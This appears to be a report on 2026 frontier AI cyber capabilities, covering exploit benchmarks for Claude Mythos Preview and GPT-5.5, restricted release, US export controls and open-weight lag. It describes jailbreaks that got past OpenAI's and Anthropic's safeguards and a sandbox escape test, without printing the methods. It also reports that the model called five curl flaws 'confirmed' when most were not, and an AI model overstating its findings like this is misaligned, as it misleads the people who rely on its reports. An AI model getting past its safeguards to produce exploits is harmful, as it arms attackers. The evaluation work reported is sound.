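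## Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 exceed the forecasts, April to June 2026

In March 2026, Anthropic's researchers wrote that their best model, Claude Opus 4.6, was far better at finding and fixing software flaws than at exploiting them. It almost never built a working exploit by itself. The company was already using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview internally, and by the time it announced that model on 7 April, this description no longer applied to its best model.

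Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview found and exploited zero-days in every major operating system and every major web browser. They put a program on a machine with no internet connection, asked the model to find a security flaw in the program, and left the model to work. They searched for unknown flaws in real software partly because the model couldn't have memorised them. The oldest flaw it found had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model for exploits overnight and had complete, working ones the next morning.

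To compare models, the team used about a thousand open-source projects from OSS-Fuzz, a programme that tests important software automatically. Each model made one attempt at each of roughly 7,000 entry points, and the team graded the worst crash from level 1 to level 5, a full control-flow hijack, in which an attacker decides what the program does next. Opus 4.6 reached level 1 in 150 to 175 cases, level 2 about 100 times and level 3 once. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes at levels 1 and 2, a handful at levels 3 and 4, and ten full hijacks of fully patched software.

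Minor crashes therefore became two to four times as common, while full hijacks went from none to ten. This is the usual pattern for tasks with many steps. The table shows a similar contrast in other tests. The first and third rows come from Anthropic's system card and from Carlini and colleagues. The last two come from Cheng and colleagues, who ran new benchmarks led by university researchers.

| Test | What counts as success | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
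|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Reproducing a known flaw from a description | 67% | 83% |
| OSS-Fuzz | Full hijack, about 7,000 entry points | 0 | 10 |
| Firefox | Working exploit, several hundred attempts | 2 | 181 |
| ExploitBench | Running any code the attacker chooses, 41 flaws | 0 | 21 |
| ExploitGym | Running forbidden code through the intended flaw, 898 flaws | 15 | 157 |

The Firefox figures are less dramatic than they look because almost every success relied on the same two flaws, and the test left out the browser's sandbox, which would normally contain an attack. Mythos Preview still did better than the older models after Anthropic removed both flaws from the test. In all, it could exploit four distinct flaws, while Opus 4.6 could exploit only one. ExploitBench is more demanding because it keeps the standard defences on.

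### AISI's results for both models

Within weeks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 performed about as well as Mythos Preview on the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) tests, and OpenAI released it to the public. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that GPT-5.5 solved 71.4% of AISI's expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, against 68.6% for Mythos Preview, a difference within the margin of error. GPT-5.4, OpenAI's previous model, scored 52.4%. No model had completed any expert-level task before April 2025.

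AISI also ran both models on its two cyber ranges. The Last Ones is a 32-step attack on a company network, and Cooling Tower is an attack on an industrial control system.

| Range | Mythos Preview, first version | Mythos Preview, newer version | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | 3 of 10 attempts | 6 of 10 | 2 of 10, later 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Not solved | 3 of 10 | Not solved |

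AISI found that the first version of Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. In Cooling Tower, it got stuck in the ordinary computer network and never reached the industrial equipment, so its failure was weak evidence about its ability to attack such equipment.

The newer version was a later checkpoint of the same model, saved further along in its development. Its lead over GPT-5.5 on The Last Ones could be chance, since each model had only ten attempts, but it was the first model to finish Cooling Tower. AISI concluded that a notable jump in ability does not always require a new model release.

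Neither range has active defenders. An outside group that tested an early version for Anthropic also gave it a properly configured sandbox with up-to-date patches, and the model found no new way out.

### How far ahead of the trend

Epoch AI tried to measure how surprising the jump was by combining about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index. The method puts benchmark difficulty and model capability on a single scale, which makes models that took different tests comparable. Epoch AI then drew a straight line through the scores since early 2025 and calculated when that line would reach each new model's score.

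Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). The intervals overlap a little, so Mythos Preview was probably further ahead of the trend than GPT-5.5. Someone who had extended the trend line at the start of 2026 would have expected a model like Mythos Preview around November, not in April.

This lead seems to conflict with AISI's CTF results, in which the two models were level. Epoch AI explains that some early comparisons used the first version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, and that many benchmarks were nearly saturated. On Cybench, for instance, Mythos Preview solved all 35 of the tasks Anthropic ran, on every attempt, so the test could not measure how much better it was than a model that solved nearly all of them.

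Harder tests showed larger differences between the models. GPT-5.5 reached the top level on one or two of ExploitBench's 41 flaws, while Mythos Preview reached it on 16 to 18, or 21 when Cheng and colleagues combined two ways of running the test. Mythos Preview scored 29.2% on Irregular's CyScenarioBench, where GPT-5.3-Codex had failed every challenge in February.

The index is an imperfect measure of how wrong forecasters were. Much of Mythos Preview's rise comes from four tests, and nobody in January could have forecast scores on two of them, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, which appeared only in the spring of 2026. Most of the index's fifteen tests measure exploit development, so the seven-month figure is a poor measure of the other skill Anthropic had advertised, finding flaws.

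### Finding flaws, where spending also rose

No unsaturated benchmark measures how well models find flaws in source code, so Epoch AI counted the flaws reported by 21 notable organisations. The number rated high or critical was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May.

The number of flaws found depends on how many searches people run as well as on how often a search succeeds, so the 262% increase doesn't by itself show a leap in ability. It means 3.6 times as many flaws, and the organisations might have found as many by running 3.6 times as many searches with an older model. They certainly searched more. Anthropic offered its partners up to $100 million in free use of the model, and OpenAI's *Daybreak* describes a parallel effort that had scanned more than 30,000 codebases since March. Without a count of searches, nobody can say how much of the rise came from a better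 model.

The strongest evidence of Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities comes from Firefox. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay by a former penetration tester, reports that Firefox's developers fixed 423 security flaws in April, more than in the previous 15 months combined, and that Mythos Preview found 271 of them. Anthropic had already reported 112 bugs that Opus 4.6 found in Firefox, so some of the easier flaws had been fixed before Mythos Preview searched the code.

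The best evidence against it comes from curl, a tool for transferring data that runs on over twenty billion devices and installations. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026) describes a scan of curl's 178,000 lines of code. The model reported five "confirmed" security flaws. After several hours of checking, curl's security team accepted one, of low severity, and found that three were false positives and one was an ordinary bug. Stenberg, curl's lead developer, saw no evidence that the model was better at finding flaws than the AI tools he had used before.

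Those tools had led to 200 to 300 fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months, including fixes for perhaps a dozen security flaws, so Mythos Preview was searching unusually clean code. Epoch AI inferred that earlier AI had already found whatever Mythos Preview could have found there. But a later release fixed 18 flaws, one of them 25 years old, after what SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* calls a community effort. In the autumn, Stenberg's *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026) announced 22 more, one of them significant. Mythos Preview's single scan had therefore missed at least one old flaw and probably many others. This weakens any claim that the model finds everything, though repeated scans might have done much better.

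### What small models could find

In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort of AISLE, a company that sells AI security tools, gave eight small or cheap models the section of code containing a flaw that Anthropic had showcased in the operating system FreeBSD. All eight recognised the flaw, including a model that cost 11 cents per million tokens. Only one of the eight fully explained the subtler flaw in OpenBSD.

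The test skipped the hardest part of the search, which is finding the relevant function among the many thousands in an operating system. AISLE's prompt for the OpenBSD flaw also pointed to the relevant kind of error. The security company Semgrep gave other models, including Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the right files and a general instruction to find vulnerabilities, and none of them identified either flaw. Fort answers that a well-designed system can narrow the search before a cheap model looks at the code, and AISLE later rediscovered the FreeBSD flaw this way.

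Cheap models also raise too many false alarms. When Fort gave the models the repaired FreeBSD code, most still reported a flaw. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, ten of them flawed. A model that finds all ten but wrongly flags 10% of the rest produces 999 false alarms. If it wrongly flags only 0.1%, it produces about ten, and a small team can check every function it flags.

Mythos Preview may help most with finding flaws by checking whether suspected ones are real, since a model that can build an exploit can test its own suspicion before reporting it. Anthropic had professional reviewers check 198 of the model's reports, and they agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of cases. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's advantage probably lies in fewer false positives and better judgement about which flaws matter.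 The curl scan only partly supports this. Most of the "confirmed" security flaws were wrong, but Stenberg found barely any false positives among roughly twenty other bugs in the report.

### Whether the ability was a byproduct

Anthropic said that it had not explicitly trained Mythos Preview for these abilities. If they came from general improvement alone, other developers will get the same abilities as their models improve, whether they want them or not, and forecasters can predict them from general progress. Forecasters also need to know each company's training plans if the abilities came from targeted training.

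AISI suggested that cyber skill is increasingly a byproduct of better autonomy, reasoning and coding. Its main evidence is OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which roughly matched Anthropic's Mythos Preview on AISI's tests within weeks, so the skill those tests measure can't depend on a technique that only Anthropic had.

However, both companies could have trained their models for the same skill. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) describes that model as the company's first to be deliberately trained to find software flaws. GPT-5.5 came out about two months later and may have had similar training. Anthropic's *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025) called Claude's existing hacking skills byproducts, but added that a small team had now worked on making Claude Sonnet 4.5 better at finding and patching flaws. If Anthropic reused any of that work for Mythos Preview, some of the model's skill came from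 a deliberate project.

Mythos Preview searched for flaws by repeatedly reading code, guessing what was wrong and running the program. Ordinary training in program repair uses the same cycle, so a company could train a model extensively in repair and truthfully say that it had never trained the model to hack.

Mythos Preview's jump is clearest in exploitation, which is some evidence for the byproduct explanation. The team behind Sonnet 4.5 deliberately avoided skills that clearly favour attackers, such as advanced exploitation. If the 2025 training had caused the jump, the gain should have been largest in finding and patching vulnerabilities. But an equally large gain there could have gone unmeasured because the tests are saturated.

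A better test would plot cyber ability against general ability for many models. A byproduct should lie close to the line, while a model with special training should lie above it. The available data point both ways:

- Anthropic's own index of general ability rose between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast in the period leading up to Mythos Preview as it had before, depending on where the company split the trend. This suggests a broad improvement, although the error bars are large and few of the benchmarks were hard enough for the model.
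- On METR's software tasks, AISI calculated that including Mythos Preview shortened the doubling time only from 4.2 months to 4. General programming ability thus appears to have stayed much closer to its trend than cyber ability did. But METR's tasks were too short to measure the model reliably.

OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.3-Codex show how hard it is to settle the question from published scores. According to its launch post, the model solved 77.6% of CTFs, up from 67.4% for GPT-5.2-Codex, while the score on SWE-Bench Pro, a programming test, rose only from 56.4% to 56.8%. That looks like the effect of security training, but the score on Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work, also rose, from 64.0% to 77.3%, and CTFs require a lot of such work. OpenAI's system card for the same model reported no material change on professional-level CTFs, so even the size of the gain is in doubt.

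The most convincing evidence would come from training two copies of a model in the same way, except that one would get no security-related tasks, and then giving both the same exploit tests. Only a developer could run this experiment. It would be very expensive with a frontier model, but a smaller pair would still be informative. It would cost less for companies to publish what share of their training tasks involved security. Until one of them does, the most likely explanation is that general improvement accounts for most of the jump in exploit development, and deliberate training accounts for part of the skill at finding flaws.

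Even if the jump was purely a byproduct of general improvement, a forecaster outside Anthropic would have struggled to foresee it. Anthropic attributes the faster general progress to specific advances by its human researchers and has not published the details.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic expects language models to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, as automated testing tools eventually did. But it worried that attackers might benefit more at first. It therefore gave Mythos Preview only to chosen partners through Project Glasswing, under terms that limited them to cybersecurity work. Besides the $100 million in credits, it gave $4 million to open-source security organisations.

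Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview instead of blocking requests. It monitored three kinds of use: work that is almost never legitimate, such as making computer worms; risky work that defenders sometimes need to do, such as developing exploits; and common work that could cause harm, such as finding software flaws. It blocked none of them, because its partners needed to do much of this work. It planned to block the first kind and most of the second in models on general release.

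The head start was temporary. On 22 May, Cheng and colleagues predicted that models at this level would be widely available in 6 to 12 months, between November 2026 and May 2027. Some defenders also had trouble using the head start. Stenberg, for example, signed a contract for access, waited for weeks, and then accepted someone else's offer to run the scan for him.

On 9 June, nine weeks after the first announcement, Anthropic released the next model in two forms. According to Anthropic's system card, Claude Fable 5 is for general use and has safeguards that block high-risk work in cybersecurity and biology, while Claude Mythos 5 lacks those safeguards and is for a small number of trusted partners. US export controls interrupted access to Anthropic's best models later that month.

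### The charge of exaggeration

Stenberg called the excitement about Mythos Preview "primarily marketing", but acknowledged that he had seen results for only one codebase and that the model might do much better on others. He still thought that all modern models are good at finding security flaws, and that a project that doesn't use them leaves its flaws for attackers to find.

To others, Anthropic's caution seemed unnecessary if GPT-5.5, a public model, could do the same things. Schneier (2026), in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities*, noted that AISI had found the two models comparable and that anyone could use OpenAI's. GPT-5.5's release had not led to a catastrophe either. OpenAI's safeguards are unlikely to fully explain this, since AISI took only six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied.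 OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but AISI could not confirm how well the final version worked.

GPT-5.5 was comparable to Mythos Preview on CTFs and attacks on weakly defended networks, but well behind in exploit development, the skill that worried Anthropic most. The absence of a catastrophe after GPT-5.5's release is therefore only weak evidence about what a public release of Mythos Preview would have done. GPT-5.5 was much cheaper to run, so the former penetration tester thinks it was probably the better choice for most security work.

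The Decoder suggested that Anthropic might have held the model back because it lacked the computing power to serve everyone, but offered no direct evidence. Even if Anthropic was short of computing power, the security reasons could still be true.

Outsiders also had trouble checking Anthropic's claims, because it could not describe unpatched flaws. Instead, it published cryptographic fingerprints of some unpublished reports. When Anthropic releases one of these reports, anyone can compute its fingerprint again and confirm that the text has not changed since April. Until then, outsiders cannot tell from the fingerprint whether the flaw is serious.

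Both sides had something to gain. Anthropic drew attention by describing its model as too dangerous to release, and its partners received free credits. AISLE's business depends on customers believing that they don't need Anthropic's model. Schneier, who had cited AISLE's work and called Mythos Preview marketing hype, apparently advises the company. In a reply to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, Fort said that critics had confused his small experiments with AISLE's real record, which he thinks matches or sometimes surpasses Mythos Preview at finding zero-days. If he is right, that supports the doubts about Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws. It doesn't affect the results on exploits, since AISLE never showed that cheap models could build an exploit from start to finish.

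The sceptics were right that much of the ability to find flaws already existed, and Anthropic was right about exploits. Epoch AI also concluded that the abilities were not just hype, and that their wide availability would force defenders to patch much faster.

### A restriction without a cyber threshold

Mythos Preview had not reached a formal threshold when Anthropic restricted access to it. Anthropic wrote in a footnote to the system card that the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". Under that policy, the company assessed the risks from chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models and the automation of research, and concluded that catastrophic risk remained low. It reported the cyber tests in a separate chapter and gave cyber ability as the main reason for limiting access.

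The LessWrong post *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier* took the footnote to mean that the policy had failed to stop a dangerous release. A commenter replied that Anthropic might have been responding to a specific threat that the policy was not meant to cover. Either way, Anthropic made its most cautious decision about a model so far at its own discretion, since the policy did not require it.

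Under OpenAI's framework, whether Mythos Preview had reached the Critical level would at least have been a formal question. Anthropic's description of the model comes close to that level for exploits, though it is debatable whether the targets counted as "hardened", and the model failed against the well-configured sandbox. Under OpenAI's "cannot rule out" standard, there would have been a reasonable case for treating it as Critical.

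In April 2026, Anthropic did not declare that any model had crossed a cyber threshold, so a forecast of when it would do so had no event to be scored against. Yet Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview far more tightly than OpenAI had restricted GPT-5.3-Codex after designating it High.

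## Governments control access to models, June to December 2026

Anthropic had decided for itself who could use Mythos Preview. Its announcement of the model in April pushed the White House, which had opposed AI regulation, towards reviewing new models. By early May the administration was preparing to act as a gatekeeper for the most powerful models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). By the end of June it had asked developers for early access to their models, made Anthropic withdraw two models, and persuaded OpenAI to limit a launch.

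### The June executive order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. An earlier draft would have given the government access to new models for 90 days. The White House had invited technology executives to a signing ceremony but cancelled it hours beforehand, reportedly after phone calls from David Sacks, the administration's former AI adviser, and other technology leaders. According to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, the loudest objection was that the draft would slow American companies in their race with China. Critics also feared that a voluntary review could become a licensing system. The final version cut the period to 30 days.

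The order, printed in the Federal Register as *Executive Order 14409* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of models' cyber abilities. They also had to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, decides which models are covered.

The agencies had the same 60 days to design a voluntary framework with developers. A participating developer can ask whether a model still in development is covered. It can then give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model, and work with officials to choose those partners. Under this framework, the government could have had access to Mythos Preview a month before Project Glasswing's members.

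The order rests on the president's general authority. Just Security, a law and policy journal, points out that the order invokes no statute and so could not lawfully have made the review compulsory. The text also rules out using this part of the order to create any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

A company's own designation doesn't affect which models the order covers. The NSA could cover a model its developer had placed below High, or leave out one its developer had designated. Because the benchmark is classified, outsiders can't forecast when a model will reach the threshold, or check afterwards whether it did.

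The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists several ways the review could miss dangerous models. Developers might decline to take part, officials might define covered models too narrowly, or the review might be too short to find the risks. Collecting sensitive details about models and software flaws in federal systems would also give attackers a new target. The order set up a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, to coordinate finding flaws and distributing patches, but the Treasury had not specifically requested money for it in the 2027 budget.

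### Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used a much stronger power. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, which it had released three days earlier. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. The law firm Spencer Fane says Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not verify its users' nationality that quickly, so it switched off both models for everyone.

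The letter gave no details of the danger. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the concern to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to prompt Fable 5 past its safeguards. The model identified several software flaws and wrote code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then gave other models the same tasks. Several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same flaws, and every model tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the demonstration code.

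Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives shared its doubts in an open letter that called the threat overstated. If they were right, the government had withdrawn a model because of an ability that anyone could already get elsewhere.

Commerce was responding to a reported weakness in Fable 5's safeguards, and no company designation was involved. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* criticised the decision because it wasn't based on formal testing or an agreed threshold. There was also no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak was, though Anthropic has since begun drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale is based on how much ability a jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could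 discover it.

*Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) reports that the draft scale for jailbreaks runs from 0 to 4. A jailbreak scores 0 if a public tool can produce an equivalent result under similar conditions. Based on Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon finding would probably have scored 0.

The legal basis was also disputed. Commerce sent an "is informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it needs a licence for certain exports. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Commerce cited two grounds in the letter. One is a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation on exports that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia, although the letter applied to every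 foreigner.

The Commerce Department also had to treat using a model as exporting it. It had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. A bill pending in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department lacked that power.

Inside the United States, export rules apply if a company "releases" technology to a foreigner. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, Anthropic probably doesn't do this when it answers a prompt, because the user never sees the model's parameters or code. The Commerce Department could reply that a foreign company might copy some of the model's abilities by training its own model on a huge number of answers, a method called distillation. But the same rules exempt object code, the form of a program that a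 computer runs, even though an engineer can reconstruct the source code from it with a lot of work. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation probably shouldn't make a chat session a release.

One of Anthropic's customers, which has employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the directive. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department bureau responsible for export controls, told a House committee that the directive had not gone through an interagency review and had not needed one (S&P Global, 2026).

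Commerce relaxed the controls in stages. On 26 June it let a set of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, even though it was the model with fewer safeguards. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. It blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flagged more harmless programming work.

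Government testers examined both the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, considered both extraordinarily strong. That makes the 19-day shutdown harder to justify. After Commerce's action, Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, staff to help with testing, and computing power for research. These promises were similar to the voluntary commitments the executive order had sought.

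In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published on the day of the shutdown, Anthropic supported a government power to block unsafe releases through a transparent legal process. It argued that recalling a model over one narrow jailbreak would stop nearly all new releases if the same standard applied to everyone.

### A limited launch for GPT-5.6

While both Anthropic models were still offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to partners approved by the government. This was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch, according to Axios's *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). A source told Axios that officials intervened because the model had "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI began the limited release on 26 June and opened the model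 to the public on 9 July, after more government testing.

The request had no stated legal force, and OpenAI's own thresholds did not require it. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) places the strongest version, Sol, below Critical for cyber capability. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and some building blocks of an exploit, but did not produce a complete working exploit by itself. OpenAI's framework therefore allowed a public release with adequate safeguards.

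Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench while generating about a third as many tokens. This supports the officials' description. It also suggests that they were comparing new models with Mythos Preview, which was simpler than applying OpenAI's thresholds and didn't require a finished benchmark.

OpenAI accepted that its thresholds could not capture every way people might use the model or combine it with other tools, and gave this uncertainty as a reason for releasing the model in phases. But it opposed making government-approved access the norm, arguing that this would keep the best tools from defenders too.

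### An unpublished framework and voluntary audits

The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) criticised the secrecy within days. In September the legal group Protect Democracy sued to enforce its request for information about the framework (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The Information reported in November that the administration was still refusing to release information.

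Keeping the benchmark secret makes sense because a company that knew the questions could train its model to score just below the threshold, and a hostile government could learn which abilities American agencies fear most. These reasons don't apply to basic rules such as who may choose trusted partners or how a company can challenge a decision. The executive order describes only the benchmarking process as classified.

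On 29 September, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments made with President Trump. The law firm Arnold & Porter explained in November that "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI. On 3 December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month.

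These deadlines put the accord into practice and apply to whole companies, whether or not any model reaches a threshold. The companies must hire auditors a month before the minimum standards for their internal controls are due on 31 January 2027. Outside audits could still address a weakness in the companies' safety frameworks, which mostly leave developers to judge their own models.

### Whether this is a licensing system

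In *The Many Open Questions*, published by Lawfare in October, Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system. Outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered, who could read it, or whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, written for the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that no single government action amounts to a licence, but together they let the government decide what standard a model must meet, who gets it first and when the public can have it. OpenAI agreed to its limited release voluntarily, but it had just seen the Commerce Department force a competitor's models off the market. Conner thinks other developers will draw the same lesson from this.

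The administration rejects this description. After reports that the administration had cleared GPT-5.6, a White House official told Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" (*Scoop*, 2026). The official cited the executive order's ban on compulsory licensing and said that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models.

The official's account of the law on new releases seems right. Nobody has identified a rule that would have stopped OpenAI from launching GPT-5.6 to everyone in June. But a source told Axios that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who had signed the letter to Anthropic, wanted every relevant part of the government to have tested and approved the model. A company in that position would reasonably expect trouble if it went ahead without approval. OpenAI had already been working with officials on the release before the government acted against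 Anthropic, so fear of similar treatment can't explain all of its cooperation.

The arrangement also lacks the protections of an ordinary licensing system, such as published criteria and a right of appeal. Conner worries that an administration could use it to help allies or punish companies it dislikes, and notes that the Defense Department had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February. Outsiders have reason to be suspicious because of that dispute, but it does not show why Commerce acted in June. Conner accepts that another administration might legitimately have restricted the same models, and wants Congress to create a temporary power to impose such restrictions, with public disclosure and court review.

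### Britain's warnings and joint tests

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had begun warning organisations before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes the NCSC's March assessment of models attacking a simulated company network. Over 18 months, the best public models had gone from making almost no progress to completing more than half of the attack, at about £65 per attempt, though none had finished it. The NCSC also found that the models' attacks were fairly easy to detect, which gave defenders an advantage for the time being.

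The NCSC advised organisations to improve their basic security and to use AI in their defences. This advice is useful even if forecasts of AI's abilities are wrong, because the documented AI attacks exploited familiar weaknesses such as unpatched systems and default passwords.

In July, Britain's AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shortly before Moonshot was due to publish its parameters. Neither government could withdraw the model once its parameters were public, so the test mainly helped defenders learn what to prepare for.

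### How much time restriction gives defenders

The main argument for restricting access to a model is that defenders can use it to fix flaws before attackers have anything equally good. This advantage lasts at most until an open-weight model matches the restricted one. AISI estimated how long this takes by finding older closed models that performed about as well as new open-weight ones. The table shows the results.

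| Test | Open-weight model | Closed model for comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| 70 short cyber tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| The Last Ones | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| The Last Ones | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

AISI estimates that GLM-5.2, the stronger of the two open-weight models, is four to seven months behind the best closed models overall. For open-weight models released between January and September 2025, AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months. The lag therefore shrank by roughly a third, even though the best closed models were improving quickly.

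AISI considers the longer lag on The Last Ones, one of its cyber ranges, to be weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests. AISI also made no special effort to elicit the open-weight models' full ability, so the true lag may be slightly shorter.

At the 2025 rate, an open-weight model would match Mythos Preview between October 2026 and February 2027, or between August and November 2026 at the newer rate. These dates are based on the lag staying the same, but AISI warns against assuming that open-weight models will repeat the jump that Mythos Preview made.

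Four months is a short time for repairs, less than the 135 days that Anthropic's disclosure rules allow, so a flaw reported on the first day of restricted access could still be unpublished when a comparable open-weight model appears.

Kimi K3's results in July suggest how the lag varied by skill. The model completed an average of 17 steps of The Last Ones, close to the 16 that AISI had reported for Claude Opus 4.6, released five months earlier. It finished the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the best closed models did so six or seven times. But on ExploitBench, Kimi K3 failed to run code of the attacker's choice through any of the 41 flaws, while the best closed models managed it for about 20. Defenders still had a clear lead in exploit development three months after Mythos Preview.

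Another closed model can end the defenders' head start sooner. GPT-5.6 Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench and became public on 9 July, almost exactly three months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. OpenAI's safeguards may have kept attackers from using the model's full ability, but defenders then kept their advantage only as long as those safeguards held. The government's request delayed the public release by 13 days, which extended the head start only slightly but gave officials time to test the model.

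Restriction also helps only if defenders keep their access. In June, export controls forced Anthropic to switch off Mythos 5 for the partners who were using it to find flaws, while GPT-5.5 remained available to the public. For two weeks, the controls kept the stronger tool from defenders without affecting the tools attackers already had.

Restriction might also lengthen the lag itself, because laboratories can't distill a model they can't query. Anthropic has accused foreign laboratories of using distillation to copy its models' abilities. Nobody has measured how much of open-weight progress comes from distillation, so it is unclear how much extra time restriction would give defenders.

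### Ability that comes from the surrounding software

The argument for restriction also depends on the model supplying most of the dangerous ability. Riegler and colleagues tested this with a very small model inside a larger program for finding software flaws. The full program found every flaw they had planted in a test target. After they removed the program's hand-built parts, the same model found few or none.

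The result comes from one artificial target and one tiny model, so it is weak evidence of how much a frontier model needs such help. The hand-built parts accounted for almost all of the result, and building them took skill. A stronger model could be dangerous because its user wouldn't need that skill. The choice of model clearly matters too, as the gap between Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 on ExploitBench shows.

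Riegler and colleagues also describe broader evidence from another research team. On a test of command-line work, the same model completed from 20% to 80% of the tasks, depending on the software around it. With suitable software, an open-weight model found ten previously unknown flaws in a widely used browser. The search ran for a week on 192 specialised processors, computing power that many criminals could not easily afford.

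Riegler and colleagues conclude that restricting models is necessary but not sufficient. They want whoever builds and controls a complete system to be responsible for assessing what it can do, a role that current law does not clearly cover. Forecasters who rely on the open-weight lag may overestimate the time available, because someone could give an attacker a new ability by writing better software for a model that is already public.

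Their other experiment concerns the kind of evidence that led to the June shutdown. They sent 225 attempted jailbreaks to an older Claude model, and an automated judge rated 40% of them successful. A person then read the answers and found no usable harmful content. Nobody else made this check, though other automated graders agreed that the model was much harder to jailbreak than a competitor. A government that acts on a reported jailbreak without checking the model's output could easily be responding to a false alarm.

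### Allies who lose access

The export controls also cut off businesses and government users in allied countries, without warning or any remedy under their contracts. British users lost access to Fable 5 even though AISI had helped test its safeguards before release. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, by the British defence think tank RUSI, describes the episode as part of a shift in which decisions about access move from open politics to national security.

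Woodward and Rogoyski argue that access to frontier AI is becoming part of a country's cyber defence, and that the United States has shown it can withdraw that access within days. They consider this mainly a future danger, because most successful attacks still exploit basic security failings. The danger will grow if defenders come to rely on models that only American companies offer.

Few allies could build their own replacements. The United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used for frontier AI, and the cost of training the best models grows 2 to 3.5 times each year. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore recommend that smaller countries negotiate guaranteed access, share computing resources with their neighbours, and learn to run models on hardware they control.

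They also recommend open-weight models as a backup, since no foreign government can switch off a copy that has already been downloaded. Kimi K3's results show that this backup would have been poor in July 2026 for work that depends on exploit development. It will improve as the lag shrinks, but attackers will get the same models at the same time. Each sudden withdrawal of an American model also gives allies another reason to support open-weight developers, whose progress shortens the time that restriction is supposed to provide.

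## The first Critical designation and what followed, August to December 2026

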